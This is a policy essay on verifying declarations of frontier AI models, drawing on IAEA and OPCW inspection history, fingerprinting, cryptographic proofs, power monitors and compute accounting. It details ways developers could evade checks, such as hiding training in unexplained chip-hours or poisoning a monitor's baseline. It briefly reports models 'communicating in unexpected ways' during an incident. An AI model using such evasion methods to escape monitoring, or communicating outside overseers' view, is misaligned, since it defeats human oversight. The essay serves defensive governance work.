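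**Fingerprints.** Other researchers look for a fingerprint, a small set of answers that identifies a model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes how to identify a model from the distribution of its single-token answers to everyday questions, using at most a few hundred output tokens per audit. The auditor rewords the questions each time to keep the provider from preparing for them.

In Lu and colleagues' comparison, two older fingerprinting methods caught 32 and 64 percent of substitutes at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, even though the substitutes had not been specially adapted to evade them. The better method was very good at telling apart different models from the same developer, but no better than guessing when the substitute was a further-trained version of the declared model. That is a serious weakness for checking an inventory, because a developer might well want to hide a version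 with its safeguards trained out. A fingerprint is more useful as a quick first check than as grounds for accepting an entry.

**Cryptographic proofs** would let an inspector check an output without having the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which the developer publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. After the model responds, the developer's software proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation were consistent with those weights.

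Song checked about 3.8 million pieces of honest computation on five models and found no false rejections. The system also passed all 14 of his cheating tests. Proofs still take a lot of computing time. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, and a trillion-weight model is more than 1,600 times larger.

The default settings would also let a developer skip or replace just under half of the computation in every response. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would make a proof require about 6.6 times the resources.

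Some secure chips can measure the code and weights loaded into them and sign the result with a secret key, a process called attestation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this to show that the model an evaluator tests is the same one the developer deploys. A signature is either valid or not, so rounding does not affect the check. But anyone who extracted the key could sign false statements, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. The paper argues these points but reports no measured error rates.

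Song objects that attestation only shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer. That may not help rival governments. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Attestation could be more useful to a domestic regulator that already trusts the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues add that developers might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

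Researchers designed several of these methods for customers who suspect a company of substituting a cheaper model. An inspector may instead worry that staff are using a stronger model than the declared one. Re-running outputs would reveal either kind of substitution, but the incentives to fake records differ. Song notes that producing a convincing record afterward costs at least as much as running the declared model honestly, so a company trying to save money has no reason to do it. A developer with a secret and much better model might accept that cost and run the declared model just to fill the records. To prevent this, inspectors should choose some of the outputs from the company's real work, for example by picking a change to its code and asking for the record of the model that wrote it.

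### Checking the declared use

An entry can name the right model and still misstate how it is used. For example, a developer might declare that a model is only being tested when it is also running experiments on its own. If the declaration must list every category of use that a model has permission for, the inspector can start by checking the company's access controls.

The inspector could then pick a deployment and a day at random and compare three sets of records. Job schedulers, the programs that assign work to chips, show when the model ran, on how many chips, and who started it. Access logs show which people and programs sent it requests. The company's code repository shows whether the model's account made any changes. If a model declared as "under test" had been changing production code every night, these records should contradict its entry.

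The developer keeps all of these records, however, and could alter them. Cankaya proposes a system, so far only a design, in which monitoring devices would make that harder by hashing all the data entering and leaving the AI servers. The developer would keep the data, along with a manifest of what each stretch of it was for. The inspectorate could then pick a stretch, and the developer would have to produce data that matched the hashes or fail the check. A secure system on the site would re-run the work and compare it with the manifest, revealing little more than whether they agreed. A mismatch might be caused by a false claim or a technical fault, so the two sides would need an agreed procedure for finding out which.

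Physical measurements could provide evidence that does not depend on the developer's records. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single GPU. He first recorded the current while the GPU was doing only what had been declared, either running a model or sitting idle, and then looked for departures from this pattern.

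The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. When Kimpson disguised training in other ways, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches of hidden training.

These results come from one chip running a small model with 168 million weights, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise in response to the detector. False alarms would also be a problem at scale, since 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour at the same rate.

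A more dangerous weakness is that the monitor may treat training as normal if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording the declared work. In one test, adding 18 short stretches of training to 340 stretches of declared work stopped the monitor from detecting one type of hidden training at all, and it raised no alarm to show that anything was wrong. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording closely.

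Even a perfect monitor of this kind could only tell whether a model is being trained or run. The same model can serve as an engineer's coding assistant and as an unsupervised research agent, drawing current in much the same pattern in both roles. The roles differ in what the model may do without approval, which inspectors have to learn by checking permissions and logs and talking to people.

Interviews may be the easiest of these checks to start with. An inspector could choose engineers at random, ask which models they used last week and for what, and compare their answers with the declaration. Baker and colleagues list interviews and whistleblower programs among the simplest options, since both have precedents and need no new technology. But they say it is unclear how well either works, because that depends on how many people know about the deception and how well they lie. A false entry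 about a coding assistant that a thousand employees use would be hard to sustain. OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face incident had few users, so random interviews could easily have missed all of them.

### Models that are not on the list

Suppose the developer in the example has a sixteenth finished model, undeclared and running on servers the inspector doesn't know about. The 15 declared entries could still pass every one of these checks. The sixteenth model could not be in the sample, however large the sample was, because N in the formula is the number of entries on the list.

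## Completeness: finding models that were left out

To find a model left out of a declaration, an inspector has to work out what the developer could have made and compare that with what it declared, or search for a model that may not exist.

The IAEA had the authority to look for undeclared material long before it tried. Rockwood recounts in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the committee drafting the standard safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971 rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material a state had reported. Even so, for the next 20 years inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared facilities and assessed each facility separately. That changed after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991 showed how much this approach could miss.

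The phrase "correctness and completeness" came out of a discussion in the office of Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews published by the American national laboratory PNNL, former IAEA officials recall debating whether a correct declaration was necessarily complete and deciding that it wasn't.

Some governments later argued that the IAEA could follow up signs of undeclared material but had no right to look for them. Rockwood, a lawyer at the agency for 28 years, quotes Blix comparing this approach to someone looking for a lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to look there. An inspectorate that only computed the hashes of declared files would also be searching only where it is easy to look, and would not find models the developer had left out.

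### North Korea's 1992 report

North Korea submitted its first report on May 4, 1992. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), officials declared about 100 grams of separated plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a plant has to extract it chemically before it can go into a weapon. North Korea said its Yongbyon plant had done this only once, in the spring of 1990, with a few damaged fuel rods.

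IAEA inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the liquid waste, and the residue inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handled the finished product. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe, and the United States analyzed the samples and found three contradictions.

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, which chemical separation removes. After separation, a little under 5 percent of the plutonium-241 turns into americium each year, so the amount of americium shows roughly how long ago the separation took place. The glove-box samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

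The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the declared plutonium, although both should have come from the same rods. The fuel appeared to have been irradiated for longer than North Korea had stated, which implied more plutonium in total. According to an IAEA statement, the mismatch between the waste and the declared plutonium pointed to both plutonium that North Korea had not declared and waste that it had not shown.

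North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought the North's explanations might account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the glove-box measurements.

The samples showed that the declaration was incomplete, but not how much plutonium it left out. The undeclared plutonium amounted to a few tens of grams at most if it came from a small research reactor, but could have been several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor at Yongbyon. Albright used intelligence as well as the inspections to estimate that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

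The missing waste might have settled the question. American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste sites, both camouflaged shortly before inspections began. Early pictures of one site showed a two-story building, but in later ones earth hid the lower story. When IAEA officials visited in September 1992, they saw what looked like a one-story building under military control. North Korea refused to let them return to take samples, even after the IAEA demanded a special inspection, a visit beyond its routine access. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that on April 1 the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement.

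A year later, North Korea destroyed another source of evidence. Inspectors had wanted to select a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the larger reactor to check North Korea's claim that the fuel had been there since 1986. The operators unloaded the rods so quickly that by June 2, 1994, inspectors could no longer do this. The operators offered samples from the storage pond instead, but nobody could tell where in the reactor those rods had been. About a decade after North Korea's declaration, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* on the country's removal of monitoring equipment stated that the agency still could not verify the declaration.

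Inspectors of AI models would have less physical evidence than nuclear inspectors. North Korea had no easy way to change the ratio of americium to plutonium in its glove boxes, which indicated when the plutonium had been separated. A developer can edit the date on a file, and a model's weights don't show when it was trained. The most useful evidence would be records kept by other companies, such as electricity meter readings and chip invoices, and logs that the developer had already handed over or committed to. If a developer deleted its scheduling logs before an inspection, inspectors would lose evidence of past training runs, much as they lost evidence of past plutonium production when North Korea unloaded its reactor.

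### South Africa's production records

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it signed its safeguards agreement in September 1991. It melted down the weapons' highly enriched uranium, which one inspector recalled as several hundred kilograms, and declared the uranium to the IAEA without mentioning the weapons. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the declaration was complete.

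Inspectors approached this with a material balance, which resembles checking a bank account against its statements:

Expected stock = opening stock + production and imports − exports, use and losses

They then measure the actual stock, and the difference is called material unaccounted for. A positive difference may indicate theft, a hidden stock, or poor measurement.

The method works particularly well for enrichment because enrichment plants concentrate uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, without creating any. All the uranium-235 that enters a plant must come out in the enriched product or the depleted leftovers, unless it sticks to the equipment or escapes as gas. If South Africa had hidden some enriched uranium, the declared amounts of uranium-235 should have added up to less than what went in.

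South Africa's uranium accounts did not add up at first. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported apparent discrepancies at both enrichment plants. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, explains that the pilot plant, which had made the weapons material, was hard to check because far more uranium-235 remained in over 270 cylinders of depleted uranium than in the highly enriched product. The operators had never measured the depleted uranium precisely because they thought it was nearly worthless.

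Suppose the cylinders held 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and the measurements were off by 3 percent. The error would be 30 kilograms, more than the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. A small percentage error in a large, neglected quantity could therefore hide the material the inspectors were looking for.

They got around this by estimating how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. South Africa's agreement required it to keep records for only five years, but the operators had kept about 15 years' worth. The team compared the declared output with records of the plant's feed, operating conditions, shutdowns and, from 1980 on, electricity consumption. An inspector reconstructed the plant's history with a hand calculator. He told PNNL's interviewers that he gave his own estimate before he learned the declared figure.

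The inspectors also checked whether the records were genuine. They took samples to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated the ink and paper and all reached the same result. The inspector had not expected forgeries, because he had read enough of the records to recognize the habits of individual operators.

The work took 21 months. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the plant could have made about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared, and that further work had greatly reduced the discrepancy in the plant's balance. The discrepancy at the other plant, which made reactor fuel, still needed attention. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the IAEA did not state until around 2010 that it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity in the country.

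South Africa cooperated throughout and gave inspectors a standing invitation to visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason." But it withheld shipping documents that would have identified its foreign uranium suppliers. North Korea provided few operating records and barred inspectors from the two sites that mattered most.

An accurate inventory of South Africa's uranium left out why the country had made it. In 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that anything was missing, and did not mention weapons. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the nuclear weapons program in March 1993. One former inspector said that if he had not, the agency would have had to raise the subject itself, since South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. A list of AI models could likewise include every model but leave out what each is for.

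### The Additional Protocol

In December 1993 the IAEA's board approved a plan to strengthen safeguards. It was called Programme 93+2 because the staff were supposed to finish within two years, in time for a treaty conference in 1995. Some of its measures needed no new authority. The most important of these was to evaluate everything known about a country together instead of facility by facility. Earlier in 1993, as part of the North Korean case, the agency had presented its board with information from other governments for the first time.

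The remaining measures became the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997. Critics have asked why the IAEA needed the protocol if the original agreements already covered undeclared material. Rockwood answers that those agreements gave the agency the duty but few tools to carry it out, chiefly special inspections. Under the protocol, states routinely provide more information and give inspectors access to more places, so the agency can notice signs of undeclared work earlier.

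Even with these tools, completeness takes years to establish. According to the IAEA, 137 countries had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2024, but it could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed. South Africa adopted its protocol in 2002 and waited about eight years for the IAEA to conclude that all its nuclear material was in peaceful use. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, so an inspectorate that took eight years would be reporting on models no longer in use.

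### Balancing chips and chip-hours

Developers can copy model weights freely, so counting the files going in and out of a data center would prove little. But training a large model takes many chips, which inspectors can count. In compute accounting, inspectors check that the declared work of a set of AI chips adds up to all the work those chips could have done.

Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks: verifying that the use of known AI data centers is accounted for, and verifying that nobody has a hidden data center or a large collection of chips scattered across many sites. Scher and Thiergart describe how the first task would work. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours (one chip available for one hour) remain for a violation.

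Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and accounts for 90 days:

100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours

If the declared work explains 97 percent, about 6.5 million chip-hours remain. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, they could perform:

6.48 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If everything else in the account is true, the developer could have trained an undeclared model from scratch on these chips during the quarter, but only one below the threshold.

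This result depends on the assumptions. If the hidden training ran at 6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same chip-hours would yield 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. If the developer left 3 percent of its chip-hours unexplained in two successive quarters and used both for one model, the total could reach 1.9 × 10²⁵. An inspectorate would therefore have to add up unexplained time across successive accounts. To rule out a hidden training run above the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations within one quarter, the developer would need to explain only about 68 percent of that quarter's chip-hours.

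Larger developers would need more precise accounts. With a million chips, 3 percent of a quarter's computing would come to 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so ruling out a model at the EU threshold would mean explaining about 99.7 percent of the quarter's computing. South Africa's depleted uranium posed the same problem, because a small error in a very large quantity could hide something important.

The table shows what an account might look like for the 100,000 chips. The figures are invented for illustration.

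| Use | Million chip-hours | Share | Possible operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 64.8 | 30% | 9.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Smaller research experiments | 43.2 | 20% | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Running models for customers | 75.6 | 35% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Running models for staff and research agents | 17.3 | 8% | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Idle or under repair | 8.6 | 4% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Unexplained | 6.5 | 3% | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |

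Every category except the unexplained one is large enough to hide a model above the EU threshold. A developer could record one big training run as hundreds of small experiments, or claim that busy chips were idle. Outsiders would learn something about a company's priorities from published percentages like these, but the inventory would not be much more credible unless inspectors could see the individual jobs behind each row and check a sample of them.

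Power meters could test the claim that chips were idle, since busy chips draw much more electricity. Inspectors could also re-run parts of a declared training job to see whether they produce the recorded results. It would be harder to check how efficiently the declared work ran. Suppose the developer reported that a training run took 50 million chip-hours when better software had let it finish in 40 million. It could use the other 10 million for hidden work, and its declared chip-hours would still add up to the expected total. Baker and colleagues say that estimating the best efficiency a job could achieve on a given set of chips, and how much power it should draw, is an open research problem.

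The inspectorate would also need a separate balance for chips. It would add purchases to the developer's opening stock, subtract chips sold or scrapped, and compare the result with a count. If purchase records implied 104,000 chips and inspectors found 100,000, the missing 4,000 could perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a quarter. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers, because few companies make advanced AI chips and a covert data center may be hard to detect.

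### Six ways to detect undeclared work

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They intend each layer, if fully developed, to verify compliance on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Have each chip log traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Developers may have to replace chips that are not secure enough |
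| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Measure power and other signals to estimate total computation, while trusted computers re-run declared work | Someone has to build and install the sensors and the trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Let staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
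| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The sensor layer comes closest to a material balance. It checks that declared jobs are genuine and that together they account for the computation the sensors detected.

The layers are less independent for hidden sites than for known ones. A network tap or power meter measures only the equipment it is connected to. Verifiers would have to learn about an undeclared cluster of older chips, without taps or special security features, from chip records, employees or intelligence agencies. The IAEA faced a similar problem in North Korea, where its samples showed that something was missing, but satellite photographs led it to the suspected waste sites.

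### What compute accounting would miss

The comparison with uranium depends on three premises: making a model takes a lot of computation, inspectors can see that computation, and the threshold continues to separate important models from unimportant ones. All three are reasonable for a frontier model trained from scratch in the developer's own data centers, but less so for other models.

Copying a model takes almost no computation, so the account would not reveal a duplicate set of weights on an undeclared disk. Running the copy does take chips, but the unexplained 3 percent in the example is equivalent to 3,000 chips, enough to keep more than 90 copies running all quarter if each needed 32. The account could rule out secret use on a very large scale, but a small research team could easily go unnoticed.

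Derivatives that take little compute to make are an even bigger problem. The small fine-tuning job described earlier, at 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, would take 83 chip-hours out of the 216 million at the assumed speed. No realistic meter could detect this. The best reply is that a derivative needs a parent model. If the account showed that the developer had declared every large training run, inspectors would at least know which model families the hidden derivatives could belong to. They would still have to search for the derivatives in storage catalogs, job logs and access records.

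Distillation is similar, although it may leave a larger trace. Suppose a developer trains a student model with 50 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model with a trillion weights. Training the student takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. Generating the text takes roughly two operations per teacher weight for each token, or 4 × 10²⁴, nearly seven times as much. An inspector might therefore notice the teacher's unusual workload before the student's training. But the two together use only about 1.5 percent of the quarter's chip-hours, so they would still fit in the unexplained 3 percent. The developer could also avoid most of the computation for generating text by reusing what its models had already written for customers or staff.

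If a company stole a rival's model and left it out of its inventory, its account would still balance. The best defense is to prevent the theft. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep weights from leaving a data center, combined with close monitoring of that data center. After a theft, inspectors could find the model only by coming across it in use or by finding a file whose hash matches the one the rival declared.

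Distributed training makes the computation harder to detect. With fast enough connections and suitable software, several modest sites can train one model together. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. At the assumed speed, one site of that size could reach 10²⁵ operations in 58 days, and ten could reach 10²⁶ in the same time. Tracking chips would still help, because spreading them out does not reduce the number needed.

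Scher and Thiergart also propose that inspectors limit the connections between chips, so that groups of, say, 128 chips could exchange data quickly within each group but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection could carry the text going in and out of a finished model, but it would be too slow to train a large model efficiently across many groups. This is one of the more promising ideas for AI because the inspector would not need to see any code. It would suit data centers that only run models, but not a developer's training cluster, which needs fast connections.

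As algorithms improve, models trained below the threshold become more capable. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by half every year, then after three years a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations could match one that had taken 10²⁵. To rule out a hidden model of that smaller size, the developer in the example would have to explain 99.6 percent of its chip-hours instead of about 97 percent. Regulators could lower the threshold regularly, but each reduction would bring in more companies and require better measurements. They could also set the threshold relative to the largest declared runs, since a rival is likely to worry most about a hidden model that could compete with the best known ones. A relative threshold would not help if the developer had made a secret breakthrough in efficiency.

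Finally, a developer could rent chips from a cloud provider and leave them out of its total. This is easier to address than most of the other objections, because the provider has records and needs to be paid. An inspectorate could require both companies to report large rentals and compare the two reports with bank payments. Rentals from a provider in a country outside the scheme, or through a shell company, would be harder to catch. To find those, the inspectorate would again depend on chip tracking, employees and intelligence.

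Compute accounting is much better at finding an undeclared family of models than an undeclared model in a known family. Verifiers who had accounted for 97 percent of OpenAI's chip-hours would probably still have missed the little-used checkpoint that the company overlooked after the Hugging Face break-in.

### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research before anyone could use them. The main exception was physical inspection, in which inspectors could use existing technology to count the chips in data centers and install cameras to check that none left. Scher and Thiergart argued that such access can often substitute for devices that don't exist yet, if governments are willing to grant it.

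They also estimated that a secure processor placed beside each AI chip might take less than two years to design and test, and could then be fitted to existing chips. One version of this processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. They were more pessimistic about re-running work, because rival governments would need a computing facility that both trusted.

A year later, Baker and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful about the eventual system. They found plausible ways to address every obstacle they identified, but expected that determined governments could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research progressed substantially. They thought interviews and whistleblower programs were the closest to ready.

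Later work has not closed the gap, because Cankaya's monitoring system is still a design and Kimpson tested his power monitor on only one chip.

A national regulator has an easier task than two rival governments checking each other, because it can demand invoices, enter buildings and prosecute people who lie to it. It could begin with chip counts, scheduling logs, electricity bills and cloud contracts, none of which require new hardware. With these it could roughly compare the computing power available with its declared uses, probably well enough to notice a large undeclared training run but not a fine-tuned variant. As in South Africa, the result would depend on how many old records the operator had kept.

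## Challenge inspections and other ways to contest a declaration

A regulator that finds a gap in a developer's compute account, or hears from an employee about an unlisted model, needs a way to follow up. Arms control agreements provide four instruments for this, which differ mainly in where an inspectorate may look:

- A request for clarification makes the declarer answer a question by a deadline. A regulator could ask which model wrote a published proof, but it would get only the developer's word.
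- A routine visit compares a declared place with its declaration. At a listed data center, inspectors would check the hashes of stored models against the inventory.
- Access to related places covers what surrounds a declared place, such as an unlisted server room in a listed data center.
- A challenge inspection takes place at short notice because someone suspects a violation, and it can go to places that the declaration does not mention. Inspectors could enter a data center that the developer had never listed.

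Routine visits can turn up some undeclared activity. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, OPCW inspectors at a chemical plant check its annual declaration and confirm that it is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, the category that includes nerve agents. But routine visits cover only plants that a government has declared.

### The timetable of a chemical weapons challenge

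Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control. The convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* establishes this right, and an annex, *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets most of the deadlines.

The requesting state sends its request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council of 41 member states. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or 31, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it.

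| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The director-general tells the inspected state which site the inspectors want to see |
| Arrival | The inspectors reach the agreed point of entry, usually an airport |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the proposed boundary of the site or proposes another |
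| 36 hours | The host has brought the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 hours | The host has let them inside, though the two sides negotiate how much they see |
| Up to 84 hours after that | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

With the minimum notice, a host can therefore keep inspectors out of an undeclared place, where a violator would have the most to hide, for 120 hours. Inspectors get into declared weapons sites and industrial plants much sooner, because the host has to bring them to the boundary within 24 hours and let them in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

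A five-day delay may be tolerable for chemical weapons. Inspectors can take air and soil samples from the boundary and check the cargo of departing vehicles. They may not search departing staff or their private cars, but tons of nerve agent would be hard to remove that way. An employee could, however, leave with a two-terabyte AI model on a drive in a coat pocket. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could also send out 540 terabytes in five days, enough for 270 models of that size.

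### Why no state has used it

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and no state has requested a challenge inspection under it. In 2003 its members asked the OPCW's staff to stay ready for one, and the staff still report on their preparations, most recently in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

States have often suspected each other of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the record of a 28-expert workshop, notes that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection. Cuba had accused the United States of violations at Guantanamo Bay.

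The best-supported explanation is that making a formal accusation is politically damaging for the accuser. In 2002 John Bolton, then a senior US arms control official, complained that some members treated challenge inspections as "tantamount to an abuse of political power."

Syria provides stronger evidence. In 2013 the Executive Council told the OPCW's staff to inspect any site that a member identified as part of Syria's chemical weapons program. The director-general could decline a request as unwarranted, but the Council could not block an inspection. Trapp (2019) reports in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that no state used this right either, even after doubts about Syria's declaration grew in 2014. Removing the Council's power to block inspections did not help, because a state still had to make the accusation.

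The director-general instead set up two missions with Syria's consent, one to investigate reported attacks and the other to assess the declaration. The missions got inspectors into the country but depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. The member states had not negotiated the missions' terms of reference, which left the missions open to accusations of bias.

States may also fear that inspectors would find nothing. Tucker thought inspectors unlikely to find chemical-filled munitions even at a guilty site, although they might find a pattern of discrepancies. A badly run first challenge inspection could also make the system less credible. In the workshop's fictional case, the OPCW needed to send 30 inspectors, but the only two airlines available had room for ten each per flight. The evidence for this explanation is expert judgment and role-play, since no real challenge inspection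 has ever taken place. The accuser also has to submit the information behind its suspicion, which might expose an informant or an intercepted call.

Tucker lists fear of a retaliatory inspection as another consideration. This is plausible for a country with many military and chemical sites, such as the United States. But governments seldom explain why they did not request an inspection, so the evidence is mostly inference.

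Finally, methods quieter than a formal challenge often work. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the first declarations due from OPCW members were still missing. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, describes how it treated such lapses as a lack of capacity, sent staff to help and avoided the word "non-compliance." Compliance gradually improved, and a challenge would have been excessive for a government that had simply not done the paperwork.

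Quiet clarification has been less successful at exposing concealment. Under Article IX, a state must answer a request for clarification within 10 days. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can ask for more and call on the director-general to convene experts. Yet OPCW inspectors were still examining possible undeclared items in Syria in January 2026, almost 12 years after they began assessing its declaration.

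Sudan is the current test of Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Washington Post reported that Sudanese authorities had allegedly built a secret stock of chlorine weapons, tested chlorine bombs and drawn up a list of targets. In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general said some members had asked Sudan for clarification under that article, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a Chinese-language report by Sputnik, Russia's state news agency. The OPCW also offered Sudan technical help to investigate.

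Sudan belongs to the Council that is examining the allegations. Matiashe (2026) reports in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* that Sudan was left out of the group of African members whose terms begin in May 2027. Council members have started by asking questions, even though the public allegations of an undeclared stockpile are detailed.

### Inspections that the IAEA can request itself

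Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only governments can request a challenge inspection. The OPCW's director-general has acknowledged that the organization's staff cannot initiate any investigation (OPCW, 2025). The IAEA has more freedom because its standard agreement lets it request a special inspection when it considers a state's information inadequate.

Romania accepted a special inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992. Its new government had invited the agency to investigate the former communist government's nuclear work, and had little to lose by exposing its predecessors. Inspectors learned that scientists had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The amount was tiny, but the separation should have been declared.

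North Korea refused the special inspection that the IAEA requested in February 1993, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal gave the agency's board a much simpler basis for finding North Korea in breach than disputed plutonium measurements would have. A rule for AI should similarly make refusing an inspection a violation in itself, so that a developer could not gain by keeping inspectors out.

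The Additional Protocol makes short-notice access less confrontational, and the IAEA uses this access every year without formally accusing anyone. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, but during a site visit they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. If they are following up an inconsistency, the state first gets a chance to explain it, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the access.

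The protocol is narrower than a challenge inspection because it mainly covers sites and activities that the state has declared. Elsewhere, inspectors can ask to take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of nuclear work. A model leaves no comparable traces around a data center, so inspectors would need access to the computers inside an unlisted data center.

### Who could challenge a model inventory, and on what evidence

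The OPCW's experience suggests that a regulator should be able to start a challenge itself. Employees, rival companies and foreign governments could send it evidence, but they should not have to make a public accusation.

Employees are likely to know the most about unlisted models. A regulator should be able to act on their evidence without showing it to the developer, because if only five researchers used a model, even its name might identify the source. Rivals have the expertise to notice when a competitor's results look suspicious, but they also have a commercial reason to cause trouble. They should be able to submit evidence, but should not receive access or learn what inspectors saw.

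A foreign government cannot rely on the developer's home regulator, which might prefer to protect a national company. It would need a right under an international agreement to demand an inspection that the home government could not veto. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a suitable default, under which the inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes against it.

The most useful evidence would come from outside the developer's control. At least three kinds could justify a question or a challenge.

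Of the grounds for a challenge, an unexplained gap in the compute account is the easiest to define in advance. For the developer in the earlier example, training a hidden model at the EU threshold would take about 3.2 percent of a quarter's chip-hours. A larger gap would be a reason to investigate, although poor records could also cause it.

An incident involving an unlisted model would be stronger evidence, because the victim has its own records. After the Hugging Face intrusion became public, a regulator could have asked every frontier developer which models it was testing for hacking ability. The regulator could then have compared each answer with that developer's inventory and with traces of the attack.

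OpenAI later published its own detailed account. But Huxiu reports that, according to outside security experts, OpenAI staff had seen models communicating in unexpected ways in May and June and let training continue. Huxiu adds that OpenAI's account does not disclose this. If that is right, a voluntary report would be a poor substitute for letting outsiders question the company.

A published result that seems beyond every listed model is harder to judge, because a listed model might have solved a famous problem with more computing time, better tools or help from a mathematician. The regulator should first ask the developer to name the model and provide the records of its work. Inspectors could then re-run parts of the work to see whether the named model produces the same output.

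Public information could supply some of these leads. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes an IAEA database that automatically collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other open sources about nuclear activity. It updates twice a day, and analysts then confirm or discard the entries. Krawec proposes a similar database for AI, which would include information on research papers, patent filings and shipments of computing hardware. She rates this as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from governments or developers.

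A regulator would still have to decide how much evidence to require. Suppose developers hide a model in 2 percent of quarters, and a warning sign appears in 80 percent of those quarters and 5 percent of the others. Over 1,000 quarters, the sign would appear in 16 of the 20 quarters with a hidden model and 49 of the 980 without one. Only about a quarter of the warnings (16 out of 65) would be correct.

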